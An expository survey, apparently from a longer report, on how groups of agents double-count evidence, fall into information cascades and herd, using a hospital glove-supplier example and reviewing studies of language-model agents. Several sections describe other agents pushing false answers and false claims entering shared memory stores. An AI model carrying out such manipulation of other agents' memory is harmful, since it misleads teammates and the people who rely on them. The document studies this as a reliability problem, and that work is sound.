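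Weaker links raise the effective number of signals. If every weight is q instead of 1, that number in a long line is 1 + 2/q, which is 9 for q = 0.25 and 3.7 for q = 0.75. If each agent sees only the one before it, with full weight, the naive rule makes no mistake, because each agent adds its own signal to a total that contains every earlier signal exactly once. Dasaratha and He prove that whenever all but finitely many agents see more than one predecessor, some early agent keeps disproportionate influence and the group can become convinced of the wrong answer, so seeing a single predecessor is close to the only safe case.

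Dasaratha and He tested the effect of density on people in an experiment reported in the 2018 version of *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*. Participants acted in sequences of 40, and each guessed which of two states was true after receiving a private signal and seeing some earlier guesses. They had a 25 per cent chance of seeing each earlier guess in the 130 sparse networks and a 75 per cent chance in the 130 dense ones. Dasaratha and He had announced in advance that they would compare the last eight participants in each kind of network. In the sparse networks, these participants guessed correctly 12.6 per cent more often than people who saw no one else's guess. In the dense networks, the gain was 5.7 per cent (p = 0.024).

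Fully rational participants would not have produced this difference. Averaged over all forty positions, however, density made no significant difference, because early participants, who chose before repetition had built up, did better in the dense networks. We also can't conclude from the experiment that most people are naive in exactly this way, since a mixture of naive participants and participants who ignore everyone else would fit the results too. In earlier laboratory games by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, more participants fitted the rational model than the naive one when everyone could see all predecessors. In a more complicated network the naive model fitted better, but most choices matched neither model exactly.

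### Old information that looks new

Even agents that understand repetition can't always remove it. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, by Dasaratha, Benjamin Golub and Nir Hak, studies agents that track something that keeps changing. Its example concerns news outlets but applies equally to the glove stock. Suppose a supervisor knows the exact stock each week and many agents hear the figure a week late. Each agent also makes its own noisy count of the current stock and announces a mixture of the two, with weight w on its own count. A newcomer hears only these announcements, again a week late, and averages them. The counting errors cancel out, but the supervisor's old figure does not, because every announcement contains it. If the stock was 30 days two weeks ago and 20 days last week, and w is 0.5, the newcomer arrives at 25, and hearing more agents doesn't help.

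If half the agents count more precisely and give their own counts a weight of 0.8, their announcements average 22, while the others' still average 25. A newcomer who knows both weights can calculate last week's stock as 5/3 × 22 − 2/3 × 25 = 20. The negative weight on the second average subtracts the old information. A naive agent would never give a report negative weight, because it treats every report as separate evidence for the number in it.

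Dasaratha, Golub and Hak show that if all private signals have the same distribution, learning is worse than it could be in every network and very poor in some networks. In a broad class of random networks, rational agents can do nearly as well as if they knew the previous state, provided each has many neighbours with at least two different levels of signal precision among them. Ten copies of one model that combine old notes with similar evidence in similar proportions are likely to resemble the case where all signals have the same distribution. Mixing in agents with better or worse evidence would help only if the agents reading the notes knew whose evidence was better and could use the difference.

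### How notes become influence

Agents that share a store can repeat evidence without ever exchanging messages. Suppose that ten agents each write down an independent estimate of the glove stock, and that anyone who needs a figure averages all the notes. Each author has an influence of 0.1, and the store is worth ten signals. Later agents then read the store, place an order and write a summary of what they relied on. If three of them read agent 1's note first and repeat its figure, the store has 13 entries, of which four go back to agent 1. The next reader gives agent 1's estimate a weight of 4/13, about 0.31, and the store is worth only 6.8 signals, although nobody has deleted anything. After ten such summaries, agent 1's influence is 11/20 and the store is worth 3.1 signals. An agent's influence has become the share of entries traceable to it. (An entry that averages two notes counts half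 towards each author.)

This can happen even when no note is better placed than the rest. If each newcomer restates a random entry, an original that already has copies is more likely to gain another. The originals' expected shares of the entries stay equal, but their actual shares drift apart. Probabilists call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, the reader's estimate is on average as noisy as the mean of 5.5 independent signals, although the ten authors supplied ten.

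If a newcomer averages the whole store and writes down the result, the authors' shares don't change, but new evidence then moves the store's average less. After 90 such summaries, a fresh estimate from an eleventh source would have a weight of 1/101 instead of the correct 1/11.

All this depends on agents reading the store after others have written to it. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that agents rarely did so unless the prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting, as the original prompt did. In both versions of the experiment, GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs with that clause and in 1 of 50 without it. All the agents had looked once at the start, when the store was empty, but without the reminder they rarely looked again. A developer might well add such a clause to make agents more careful and accidentally open a channel between them.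 The entries also didn't name their author, so an agent that believed the store was private could easily mistake another agent's note for its own earlier conclusion.

To correct the count, an agent reading the store needs to know which observation each entry rests on and which other entry, if any, it derives from, so that it can count each observation once. In the store with 13 entries, the three summaries trace back to agent 1's note, so the store again counts as ten signals. Knowing who wrote each entry is not enough, because two agents that read the same e-mail have one observation between them, while one agent that read an e-mail and an invoice has two. The store must also keep the original entries, or at least the proportions in which a summary combines them. The AI Village agents that condensed their long memory files into summaries could lose both.

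### Language-model agents and repeated claims

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied how repeated claims pass from a conversation into memory. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for a plausible wrong answer. In some conditions the model answered immediately, and in others the researchers condensed the conversation into a short summary and gave it to the model in a new session. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the other agents' arguments.

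When the other agents had no special roles, GPT-4o lost 46 per cent of its correct answers immediately and 37 per cent after the summary. GPT-5 lost 27 per cent immediately and 3 per cent after the summary, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B lost 62 per cent immediately and 85 per cent after the summary. A summary can therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of a repeated falsehood, depending on the model. The effect grew with the number of agents up to about seven and then levelled off. In a second set-up, agents played scripted roles, including an authority and a doubter who is later persuaded. The effect peaked at six agents, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues think that so much coordination made the models suspicious.

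The other agents also invented supporting details, so the study doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of persuasion. Some of its figures for scripted roles after a summary are hard to reconcile. GPT-5 reportedly lost 1.7 per cent of its correct answers in that condition, which would put its error rate at 19 per cent at most, but the study lists it as 39 per cent.

Making agents distrust one another is a poor remedy. Xu and colleagues trained Llama to resist false stories, which cut the share of correct answers it immediately lost under scripted roles from 99.5 to 18.2 per cent. But the trained model also got 38.5 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong when the other agents argued for the right answer. Adding examples of good advice to the training largely solved this problem, cutting that figure to 1.1 per cent while raising the losses to false stories only to 21.5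 per cent.

Another approach is to control what enters the store. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents for six rounds. In each round, the agents read invented sources and the shared store and proposed claims, and a rule determined which claims entered the store. Another instance of the same model then answered a question using only the store. Because the researchers wrote the scenarios, they knew which sources copied others. They compared eight rules on Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5, with 100 scenarios for each model.

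When the store contained one false claim and nothing contradicting it, the answering model repeated the claim in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. When the store also contained a true claim, the model gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of cases and named both in another 29 per cent. The rules for which claims were admitted to the store therefore mattered a great deal. The table shows how often the answering model asserted a false claim when one agent had received both a source for it and a copy of that source.

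| Rule for admitting a claim | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Admit if a cited source supports it and none contradicts it | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Require two sources after merging near-identical texts | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Require an authoritative source and no contradiction | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Require two sources after merging texts that imply each other | 0% | 10% | 15% |
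| Require two sources after merging known copies | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Merging near-identical texts fails as soon as someone rewords the copy, and it also keeps out true claims. Across all scenarios, the rules that used this method to require independent sources admitted 12 to 31 per cent of false claims but only 5 to 13 per cent of true ones. The rule that required an authoritative source did best overall. With that rule, the answering model asserted falsehoods in 6 to 9 per cent of cases, compared with 22 to 47 per cent under the other rules that admitted enough claims for it to answer. But the rule relies on the label and fails when the label is false.

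Only the rule in the last row rejected every copy, but no real system could apply it because it used the researchers' knowledge of who copied whom. Li and colleagues tested it and the rule in the row above on only two of the models. A real store would have to record who copied whom as agents write. Li and colleagues' store logged what each agent read, but it couldn't identify which of those entries a new claim restated. They relied on the agents to declare this, and the Qwen agents never did. Even complete provenance records can show that five reports come from one observation, but not whether the observation is correct. When a second source independently supported a false claim, the rule that used the researchers' knowledge of copying admitted it in 95 per cent of cases, about as often as it admitted a true one (90 per cent).

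Li and colleagues also measured how much the agents' reading of the store adds to the problem. When they stopped agents from reading it in a set-up that admitted every claim, the Claude agents proposed 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of their claims had resulted from reading the store. The number of false claims written barely changed, from 28 to 27. Repetition had added support to errors already in the sources but introduced hardly any new ones. Because this set-up admitted every claim, the extra support could not affect which claims were admitted, and its effect under a rule that counts supporting reports remains untested.

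Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, try to infer the missing links when an agent consults the store. For each question, their system retrieves ten notes, and a trained network sorts them into up to six groups, putting together notes that seem to rest on the same evidence and using any recorded derivations as hints. A group counts as strongly as the note that fits it best, so further copies add no weight. The system then calculates an effective number of groups, using the formula for the effective number of signals. If the evidence is too thin or the answer too uncertain, it can search again or follow a recorded link from a note back to the one it came from.

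To test the system, Lin and colleagues added paraphrases and summaries of single sources to three existing memory benchmarks. On one of them, where copies outnumbered the correct evidence, majority voting recovered the right answer in 33.5 per cent of cases and the new system in 71.2 per cent. The new system's accuracy fell to 48.2 per cent without the step that groups the notes, and to 63.4 per cent without the recorded derivations. Much of the improvement therefore came from inference from the text, as it did with Li and colleagues' rule for texts that imply each other. In both studies, however, the researchers made the copies themselves, and agents at work may garble or combine what they read in ways that are harder to recognise.

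Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, looked at notes from real agents as well as artificial ones. Their system, GovMem, groups reports that share a source, a prompt, a tool or an earlier event. It then looks for evidence against each claim before admitting the claim, rejecting it or referring it to a person. On artificial data, 59.7 per cent of the claims admitted by counting repetitions were unsafe to store, compared with 4 per cent of those GovMem admitted. GovMem referred 15 per cent of claims to people. Counting distinct sources was no better, at 62.5 per cent.

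On 120 claims from the project's own records, the unsafe share was 37.1 per cent under a rule that checked sources and scope, and 3.2 per cent under GovMem. But GovMem referred 69 per cent of the claims to people. A cruder rule, which referred every claim whose supporting reports were not independent, had an unsafe share of 3.3 per cent and referred only 49 per cent of the claims.

The hardest test used 133 claims from the logs of coding agents. Two reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. Eleven of the rejected claims had passed an earlier check for verified evidence, which had wrongly counted things like routine test output and file listings as proof. Qi and colleagues chose these 133 as high-impact cases, and most were claims their own rules would have admitted, so the result doesn't show how often agents' notes in general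 are unsafe. The reviewers initially agreed on only 59 per cent of the claims, and most disagreements were about whether to reject a claim or review it further.

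## Information cascades: when rational agents stop using their own evidence

Agents that never count the same evidence twice can still go wrong together. In the information-cascade models of 1992, every agent reasons correctly from all it sees, yet the group can settle on the wrong answer while its members hold ample evidence for the right one. Once a cascade starts, each new agent copies earlier choices whatever its own signal says. (The word "cascade" also describes a post that users keep resharing, which is a different matter.)

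### One agent after another

Suppose the hospital's agents decide in turn whether to keep or drop the glove supplier, which is equally likely to be open or closed. Each has an independent signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each sees the earlier agents' choices but not their signals. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

The first agent has only its own signal and follows it, so the second can infer that signal from the first agent's choice. If the two signals agree, the second agent makes the same choice. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own signal. Either way, the third agent can infer both signals. If both agents dropped the supplier, the third drops it as well, even if its own signal favours the supplier, because the count is still two to one against. Since the third agent would have dropped the supplier with either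 signal, its choice gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent is then in the third agent's position, and so is everyone after it. If the first two agents chose differently, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first.

Copying thus starts once one option leads by two choices. The probability that it starts on the wrong option can be calculated by taking the agents in pairs. Both members of a pair are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both are right with probability 0.49. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts again from a tie. The group therefore settles on the wrong option with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), about 0.155. On average only 3.4 agents use their signals before copying begins, and after ten agents about 99 per cent of groups are in a cascade.

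A majority of 100 independent signals would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but the hundredth agent in the queue is right only 84.5 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a majority of five signals. If each signal is right only 60 per cent of the time, the group ends up wrong in 31 per cent of cases.

Unlike naive agents, who grow almost certain, agents in a cascade recognize how limited their evidence is. A lead of two signals gives odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.845, and the thousandth agent is no more confident than the third.

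How agents break ties also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues let them toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5 to 24.7 per cent. The second agent may then match the first only because of the toss. Two matching choices are therefore weaker evidence than they would be without it, but they are still enough to start the copying.

### Why choices hide the evidence

If agents could see one another's signals, each new agent would add evidence and the chance of error would shrink towards zero. But a yes-or-no choice conveys an agent's signal only if a different signal would have changed the choice. In a cascade, agents would make the same choice whatever their signals, so their choices give later agents no new evidence.

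No agent has a reason to prevent this. If the third agent's signal favours the supplier after two agents have dropped it, an agent that followed its signal would be right only 30 per cent of the time, given all it knows. But its choice would give everyone behind it new evidence. Economists call this an information externality, because the benefit goes to others. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, among other human cases, patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

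A developer who cares about the whole group can remove the problem by collecting judgments before the agents see one another's choices. In a model by Khanna and Slezak that the survey describes, a firm does better when employees report separately to a manager than when they announce recommendations one after another. Separate reporting also stops employees from relying on their colleagues' research instead of doing their own.

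Giving agents more options usually helps, but adding just one can do harm. Suppose each agent can keep the order, halve it or cancel it, and its loss is the square of the distance from the right amount (1 if the supplier is open, 0 if it has closed). If the first agent follows a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, its expected loss is 0.3. If it halves the order, its loss is 0.25 whether or not the supplier is open. So it halves the order, its choice reveals nothing about its signal, and everyone after it does the same. With five evenly spaced options instead of three, the group's typical error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, going from three options to 49 makes no difference. Agents that state their exact probabilities avoid the problem, provided the others know how to interpret them.

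To infer an agent's evidence from its choice, others must also know what the agent wants. Suppose that half of the agents want to match the truth, half want the opposite, and nobody knows who is who. Every choice is then equally likely whatever the truth, so agents learn nothing from one another's choices. A milder version could arise at the hospital, where an agent that drops a supplier over price looks just like one with evidence that the supplier has closed. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in a 2020 model that even tiny misjudgments of how preferences vary can make agents who repeatedly observe one another almost certain of one answer, whether or not it is true.

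### Why cascades break easily

The evidence behind a cascade doesn't grow as more agents join it. Even if a thousand agents have dropped the supplier, the public record still amounts to a lead of two signals against it. If everyone then sees an invoice that favours the supplier and is as reliable as one private signal, the lead falls to one. The next agent whose own signal favours the supplier has evenly balanced evidence and follows that signal, which ends the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile when a single public signal of this quality can break it.

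If the cascade was wrong and the public signal is right, later agents have a 59 per cent chance of settling on the truth. But public signals are wrong 30 per cent of the time and can disturb correct cascades. Overall, releasing one after copying has started cuts the chance of a wrong outcome from 15.5 to about 10.3 per cent.

Releasing the same information earlier can make things worse. If everyone starts with a public signal that is slightly more reliable than a private one, every agent follows it, and the group is right only a little more than 70 per cent of the time. A first agent with slightly better evidence than the rest has the same effect. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, according to the Talmud, and some courts still do. This suggests letting the weaker agents in a team speak first, although that order isn't always best.

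Fragility also helps distinguish a rational cascade from other kinds of stubborn agreement. In the AI Village, agents kept searching for an invented mailing list after humans corrected them. Rational agents in a cascade would have given up soon after the correction, so something other than a cascade must have kept these agents going.

### When signals can be arbitrarily strong

A group achieves asymptotic learning if the probability that the next agent chooses correctly approaches 1 as more agents act. In the example above, that probability stays at 0.845. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that, when everyone sees all earlier choices, whether a group achieves asymptotic learning depends on how strong private signals can get.

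An agent's private belief is the probability it would assign to a claim after seeing only its own signal. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) defines signals as bounded if there is some ε > 0 such that private beliefs always lie between ε and 1 − ε. Signals are unbounded if, for every ε > 0, private beliefs below ε and above 1 − ε both occur with positive probability. The 70 per cent signals are bounded because they produce only private beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7. Smith and Sørensen proved that agents learn asymptotically if signals are unbounded and fail to do so if signals are bounded.

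The failure has a simple cause. In log-odds, an agent adds the strength of its own signal to the strength of the public evidence. If no signal can be stronger than some limit M, then as soon as the public evidence exceeds M, nobody's signal can change anybody's choice, and the evidence stops growing. (If bounded signals vary continuously, agents may never ignore them entirely, but their choices can still settle on the wrong option.)

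For the other direction, suppose each agent's signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if the supplier is open and 2 − 2s if it has closed. The odds that the supplier is open are s to 1 − s, so a signal of 0.999 favours it by 999 to 1. Now suppose the public evidence makes it 99 per cent likely that the supplier has closed. Only an agent with a signal above 0.99 will still place an order. About one agent in 50 gets such a signal if the supplier is open, and one in 10,000 if it has closed. Anyone who watches long enough can tell these rates apart, so the public belief can't stay at 99 per cent.

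However, the wait may be very long. With these signals, the first ten agents all choose wrongly 3.1 per cent of the time, and the first hundred 0.3 per cent of the time. If they ignored one another, ten agents would all be wrong only once in a million cases. Each wrong choice means the next agent needs a stronger signal to dissent. The chance that the first n agents are all wrong therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so slowly that the average wait for the first correct choice is infinite.

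Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no one could tell from data whether decisive signals are very rare or never occur. For a team of ten agents, this difference matters less than how often strong evidence turns up. An agent that can call the supplier may get nearly conclusive evidence, while one that can only search old emails probably won't.

### Which networks allow learning

Agents usually see only some of those who acted before them. Daron Acemoglu, Munther Dahleh, Ilan Lobel and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled this case in 2011, allowing the set of earlier agents that each agent observes to be random. Agents know the probability distribution these sets are drawn from, but not whom any other agent observed.

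Their central condition, expanding observations, requires that for any fixed group of early agents, the probability that an agent sees nobody outside the group tends to zero for later and later agents. If a network violates the condition, asymptotic learning is impossible even with unbounded signals. Suppose that three agents independently note their conclusions about the supplier, and that everyone else reads only these notes. If each agent's signal is correct 70 per cent of the time, no reader can be right more than 78.4 per cent of the time, however many agents there are. A prominent group can also prevent learning in averaging models by keeping too much weight in everyone's opinion, whereas here the later agents weigh the three notes correctly but have too little evidence.

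When signals are unbounded, expanding observations are also enough for learning, as *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) explains. The proof relies on an improvement principle. An agent can always do as well as someone it sees by copying them, and an occasional strong signal of its own lets it do better. Consider a chain in which each agent sees only the one before it, with the signals between 0 and 1 described above. If one agent errs with probability e, the next errs with probability e − e². The first agent is wrong 25 per cent of the time, the tenth 7 per cent and the hundredth about 0.9 per cent. With 70 per cent signals, the same chain never improves, because each agent's signal is only as good as its predecessor's choice. Each agent therefore follows its own signal and is right 70 per cent of the time.

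With bounded signals, learning fails if everyone sees all predecessors. It also fails if there is a fixed limit on how many predecessors an agent can see, even if agents can choose whom to observe at no cost, according to *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (2015). But Acemoglu and his co-authors found random networks in which learning succeeds. In one example, agent n sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees all predecessors. Agents who see nobody have to follow their own signals, and Bikhchandani and colleagues call them sacrificial lambs. When someone goes against a cascade, the others know that it must be a lamb with contrary evidence. Lambs' signals are right 70 per cent of the time, so lambs deviate more than twice as often in a wrong cascade as in a correct one.

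Because the number of lambs grows without limit, the other agents eventually learn the truth, while the lambs become too rare to affect the group's accuracy. Learning is again slow, because only about 7 lambs are expected among the first thousand agents and 14 among the first million. If the lambs' positions were fixed in advance, nearly everyone else could still learn, but the agents in those positions would always be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the network would not achieve asymptotic learning in the strict sense. In 2021, Bikhchandani and colleagues considered it an open question whether any non-random network achieves learning with bounded signals.

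Agents may also choose to isolate themselves. If looking at others' choices takes enough effort, agents with strong signals decide without looking, and their independent choices then inform those who do look. This is a reason not to tell every agent in a team to check the shared notes before deciding.

### Agents that can change their minds

Teams of language models often answer several times, which gives them more chances to learn from one another. Rational agents that start with the same assumptions and repeatedly tell their neighbours their probabilities eventually agree if the network is strongly connected. When they exchange only choices, each can still copy a neighbour, so in the long run no agent does worse than any agent it observes.

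They may still fail to agree. Suppose four agents stand in a row and each sees only its immediate neighbours. The first two have signals that the supplier has closed and the last two that it is open, and an agent that finds the evidence balanced repeats its previous choice. Nobody ever switches. The two in the middle work out that the evidence is balanced, but the two at the ends never do.

*Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) shows that such stalemates are the main obstacle to learning when all links run both ways. If signals vary so finely that no single private belief has positive probability, exact ties don't occur, and the chance that the agents learn the truth approaches 1 as the network grows, whatever its shape. With signals like the 70 per cent ones, learning can fail. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* gives the intuition for infinite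 networks. Distant parts of the network settle almost independently, so if they all settle on the same answer, it is almost certainly the true one.

A star network shows how much the agents' reasoning matters. Under repeated averaging, the hub of a large star permanently kept a third of the influence. A rational hub can almost always work out the right answer from the other agents' first choices, because each of those choices depends only on that agent's own signal. The other agents then copy the hub.

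These agents care only about being right in the current round. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) studied forward-looking agents, who might choose badly now to draw out information from others. They proved that all agents in an infinite network settle on the truth, even with bounded signals, if the network is egalitarian. In an egalitarian network, each agent observes at most d others, and if one agent observes another, a path of at most L links leads back from the observed agent to the observer, where d and L are fixed numbers. The second condition rules out what economists call a royal family, a small group whom everyone observes but who don't observe everyone in return. If the family's signals are wrong, the whole population can end up wrong. A supervising agent that writes instructions for everyone but reads nobody's reports is a royal family with one member.

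This reasoning becomes extremely complicated in a network of any size, since each agent must infer what every other agent inferred. In the experiments in India and Mexico, many people didn't reason this way.

### Herding among language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known experiment with people to test how language models respond to earlier choices. In the original, the Music Lab (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), participants could sample and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some were in an "independent world" and saw no information about others, while the rest were in one of eight "influence worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. One version of the experiment arranged the songs at random, and another ranked them by downloads. Every world began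 with zero downloads, so the same songs should have succeeded in each if success depended only on the songs. But seeing earlier downloads made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the songs were ranked.

Hashemi and colleagues replaced the participants with 168,480 agents based on 13 models, using one model per population. Each agent received an invented age, sex, country and musical taste. It looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In half of the influence worlds, agents saw only how many times each song had been recommended (weak influence). In the other half, they also saw the titles ranked by that number (strong influence).

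The first measure, divergence, is zero if songs receive the same shares of recommendations as in the independent world and grows as the shares differ more. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times that level.

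The second measure was unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds. Under strong influence it averaged 0.024 across the models, compared with 0.003 for independent groups of the same size. The average song's share is 1/48, or 0.021, so the average difference between two worlds was larger than the average share. The eight models without built-in step-by-step reasoning were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people. The five reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average, though three of them fell just below the human level under strong influence.

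The first 30 agents had a large effect. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well the songs' shares in the influence worlds matched those in the independent world with how well the first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Weak influence: match with independent world | Weak influence: match of first 30 with later agents | Strong influence: match with independent world | Strong influence: match of first 30 with later agents |
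|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models, average | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 participants' choices predicted later ones better than the independent world did, both for people and for agents based on each of the 13 models. Under weak influence, this held for every model except GPT-5, but not for people. Some of this difference may come from similar tastes among agents based on one model rather than from copying. Even in the independent world, their recommendations were much more concentrated than people's downloads, so 30 of them would predict the rest fairly well without any influence. Similar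 tastes can't explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, whose later agents followed the first 30 almost exactly and the independent ranking hardly at all.

More capable models tended to be less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlation between score and unpredictability, measured relative to each model's independent world, was −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence. With only 13 models, which also differ in size and training, these results don't show that capability itself reduces susceptibility.

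People's cascades tended to correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched the ranking better in 15 of 16 influence worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. The models' choices moved towards the independent ranking in some worlds and away from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The models might still have corrected themselves in longer runs. The more capable models' cascades didn't always correct themselves either.

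These results don't measure error, because songs have no true ranking. The independent world records what a model recommends on its own, and a group that departs from it isn't wrong in the way a group is wrong about a closed supplier. The agents also had no private signals of known strength, so the experiment can't show whether they gave earlier choices more weight than a rational agent would.

The comparison with people is also inexact, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People listened to the songs, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded their favourites, whereas the models read lyrics, had to choose exactly four songs and made recommendations. Letting the models choose 12 songs reduced their average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. But people strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most models didn't. Part of what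 looks like human herding in the ranked lists may therefore be a habit of starting at the top, in which case the comparison understates how much more susceptible the models are to popularity.

In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) found a different tendency when agents knew how reliable their signals were. Language models played customers deciding whether to buy a new car, and each saw earlier customers' decisions and a private message. Compared with Bayes' rule, the models updated too little when the message agreed with what they already believed and too much when it disagreed. They therefore needed stronger public evidence than Bayes' rule requires before they ignored their private messages.

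This bias could help a group, just as coin-tossing agents would do better if they followed their own signals. If agents whose signals are 70 per cent accurate waited for one option to lead by three choices instead of two before copying, the group would settle on the wrong option 7.3 per cent of the time instead of 15.5. The early dissenters would do worse, because an agent that goes against a lead of two is right only 30 per cent of the time.

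The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because their agents had different evidence. Arghal and colleagues' agents had a message about the question they had to answer and knew how much to trust it. When Hashemi and colleagues' agents picked four songs from a list of titles, the only evidence of quality they had in the influence worlds was the recommendation counts. A song that nobody picked could not gain a recommendation, however good its lyrics were.

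## Whether dense networks settle too early

Agents in a cascade stop using their own evidence, while agents that learn by trial can stop producing evidence about an option once they have all abandoned it. The latter can happen in Bala and Goyal's model even though agents see one another's results as well as their choices. Angere and Olsson (2016) point to studies from several disciplines in which dense links harmed a group's performance, contrary to the common-sense view that more communication makes a group more competent.

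### Agents that test only what they believe in

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman used the model to study scientists. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The agents know that the first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and they don't know which. Each agent starts with a random credence between 0 and 1 that the second option is better. In every round, it tries the option it currently thinks is better a fixed number of times, then updates its credence by Bayes' rule on its own results and its neighbours'.

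Trials of the known option teach nobody anything, so an agent whose credence is below 0.5 produces no evidence, although it can still learn from neighbours who are testing. Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, write out the update as a formula, which is simplest in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (successes − failures) × log[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)]

The successes and failures are the ones the agent saw from the uncertain option in that round. Agents exchange raw results and count each one once, so they avoid the repetition that misleads agents that average.

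Zollman set ε at 0.001 and gave each agent 1,000 trials per round. If the uncertain option is the better one, 1,000 trials yield 501 successes on average, but about 46 per cent of such batches contain fewer than 500 and lower the credence of everyone who sees them. Once every credence has fallen below 0.5, nobody tests the option, so no new evidence arrives to raise anyone's credence again. By contrast, agents who wrongly favour the uncertain option keep testing it and eventually learn that it is worse.

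Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, whose credences in a new treatment are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two test it, and both get results that are 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than the old one. After all four see these results, the highest credence is 0.46, and they abandon the treatment. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own results, her credence would have been 0.56, and she would have tested it again. When the new treatment is better, both researchers are unlucky in this way 16 per cent of the time.

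### Ten agents and one misleading trial

Suppose a hospital's new glove supplier is better than its old one, and ten agents each place one trial order with the new supplier. Each order has a 30 per cent chance of going badly, independently of the others. An agent stops testing the supplier if more than half of the trials it knows about went badly. The table compares agents that see only their own trial, agents in a ring that also see their two neighbours' trials, and agents in a complete network that see all ten.

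| Trials that each agent sees | Chance that a given agent stops testing | Chance that all ten stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Its own and two neighbours' (ring) | 21.6% | 0.17% |
| All ten (complete network) | 4.7% | 4.7% |

In the complete network, each agent is best informed, but the group is most likely to give up on the better supplier. All ten agents see the same results, so any misleading results mislead all of them. When they work separately, all ten are misled only about six times in a million, so at least one almost always keeps testing.

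Permanent isolation would still be bad for the group, because on average three of the ten would drop a good supplier and never hear from the seven who kept it. The group needs disagreement that lasts long enough for the alternatives to be tested and then ends. Zollman called this transient diversity in 2010.

Research on stomach ulcers shows how such diversity can end too soon. In the first half of the twentieth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that does not easily show the species responsible. After this one careful but mistaken study, most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory for about twenty years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the theory was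 right. Nobody can know whether Palmer's study would have done less harm if fewer people had read it.

### What a complete network gains and loses

Zollman simulated rings, complete networks and wheels 10,000 times at each size. A wheel is a ring in which one agent is also linked to all the others. At every size up to ten agents, the ring was the most reliable and the slowest, and the complete network was the fastest and least reliable. In simulations of this kind with ten agents, the group finds the better option about 97 per cent of the time in a ring and 89 per cent in a complete network.

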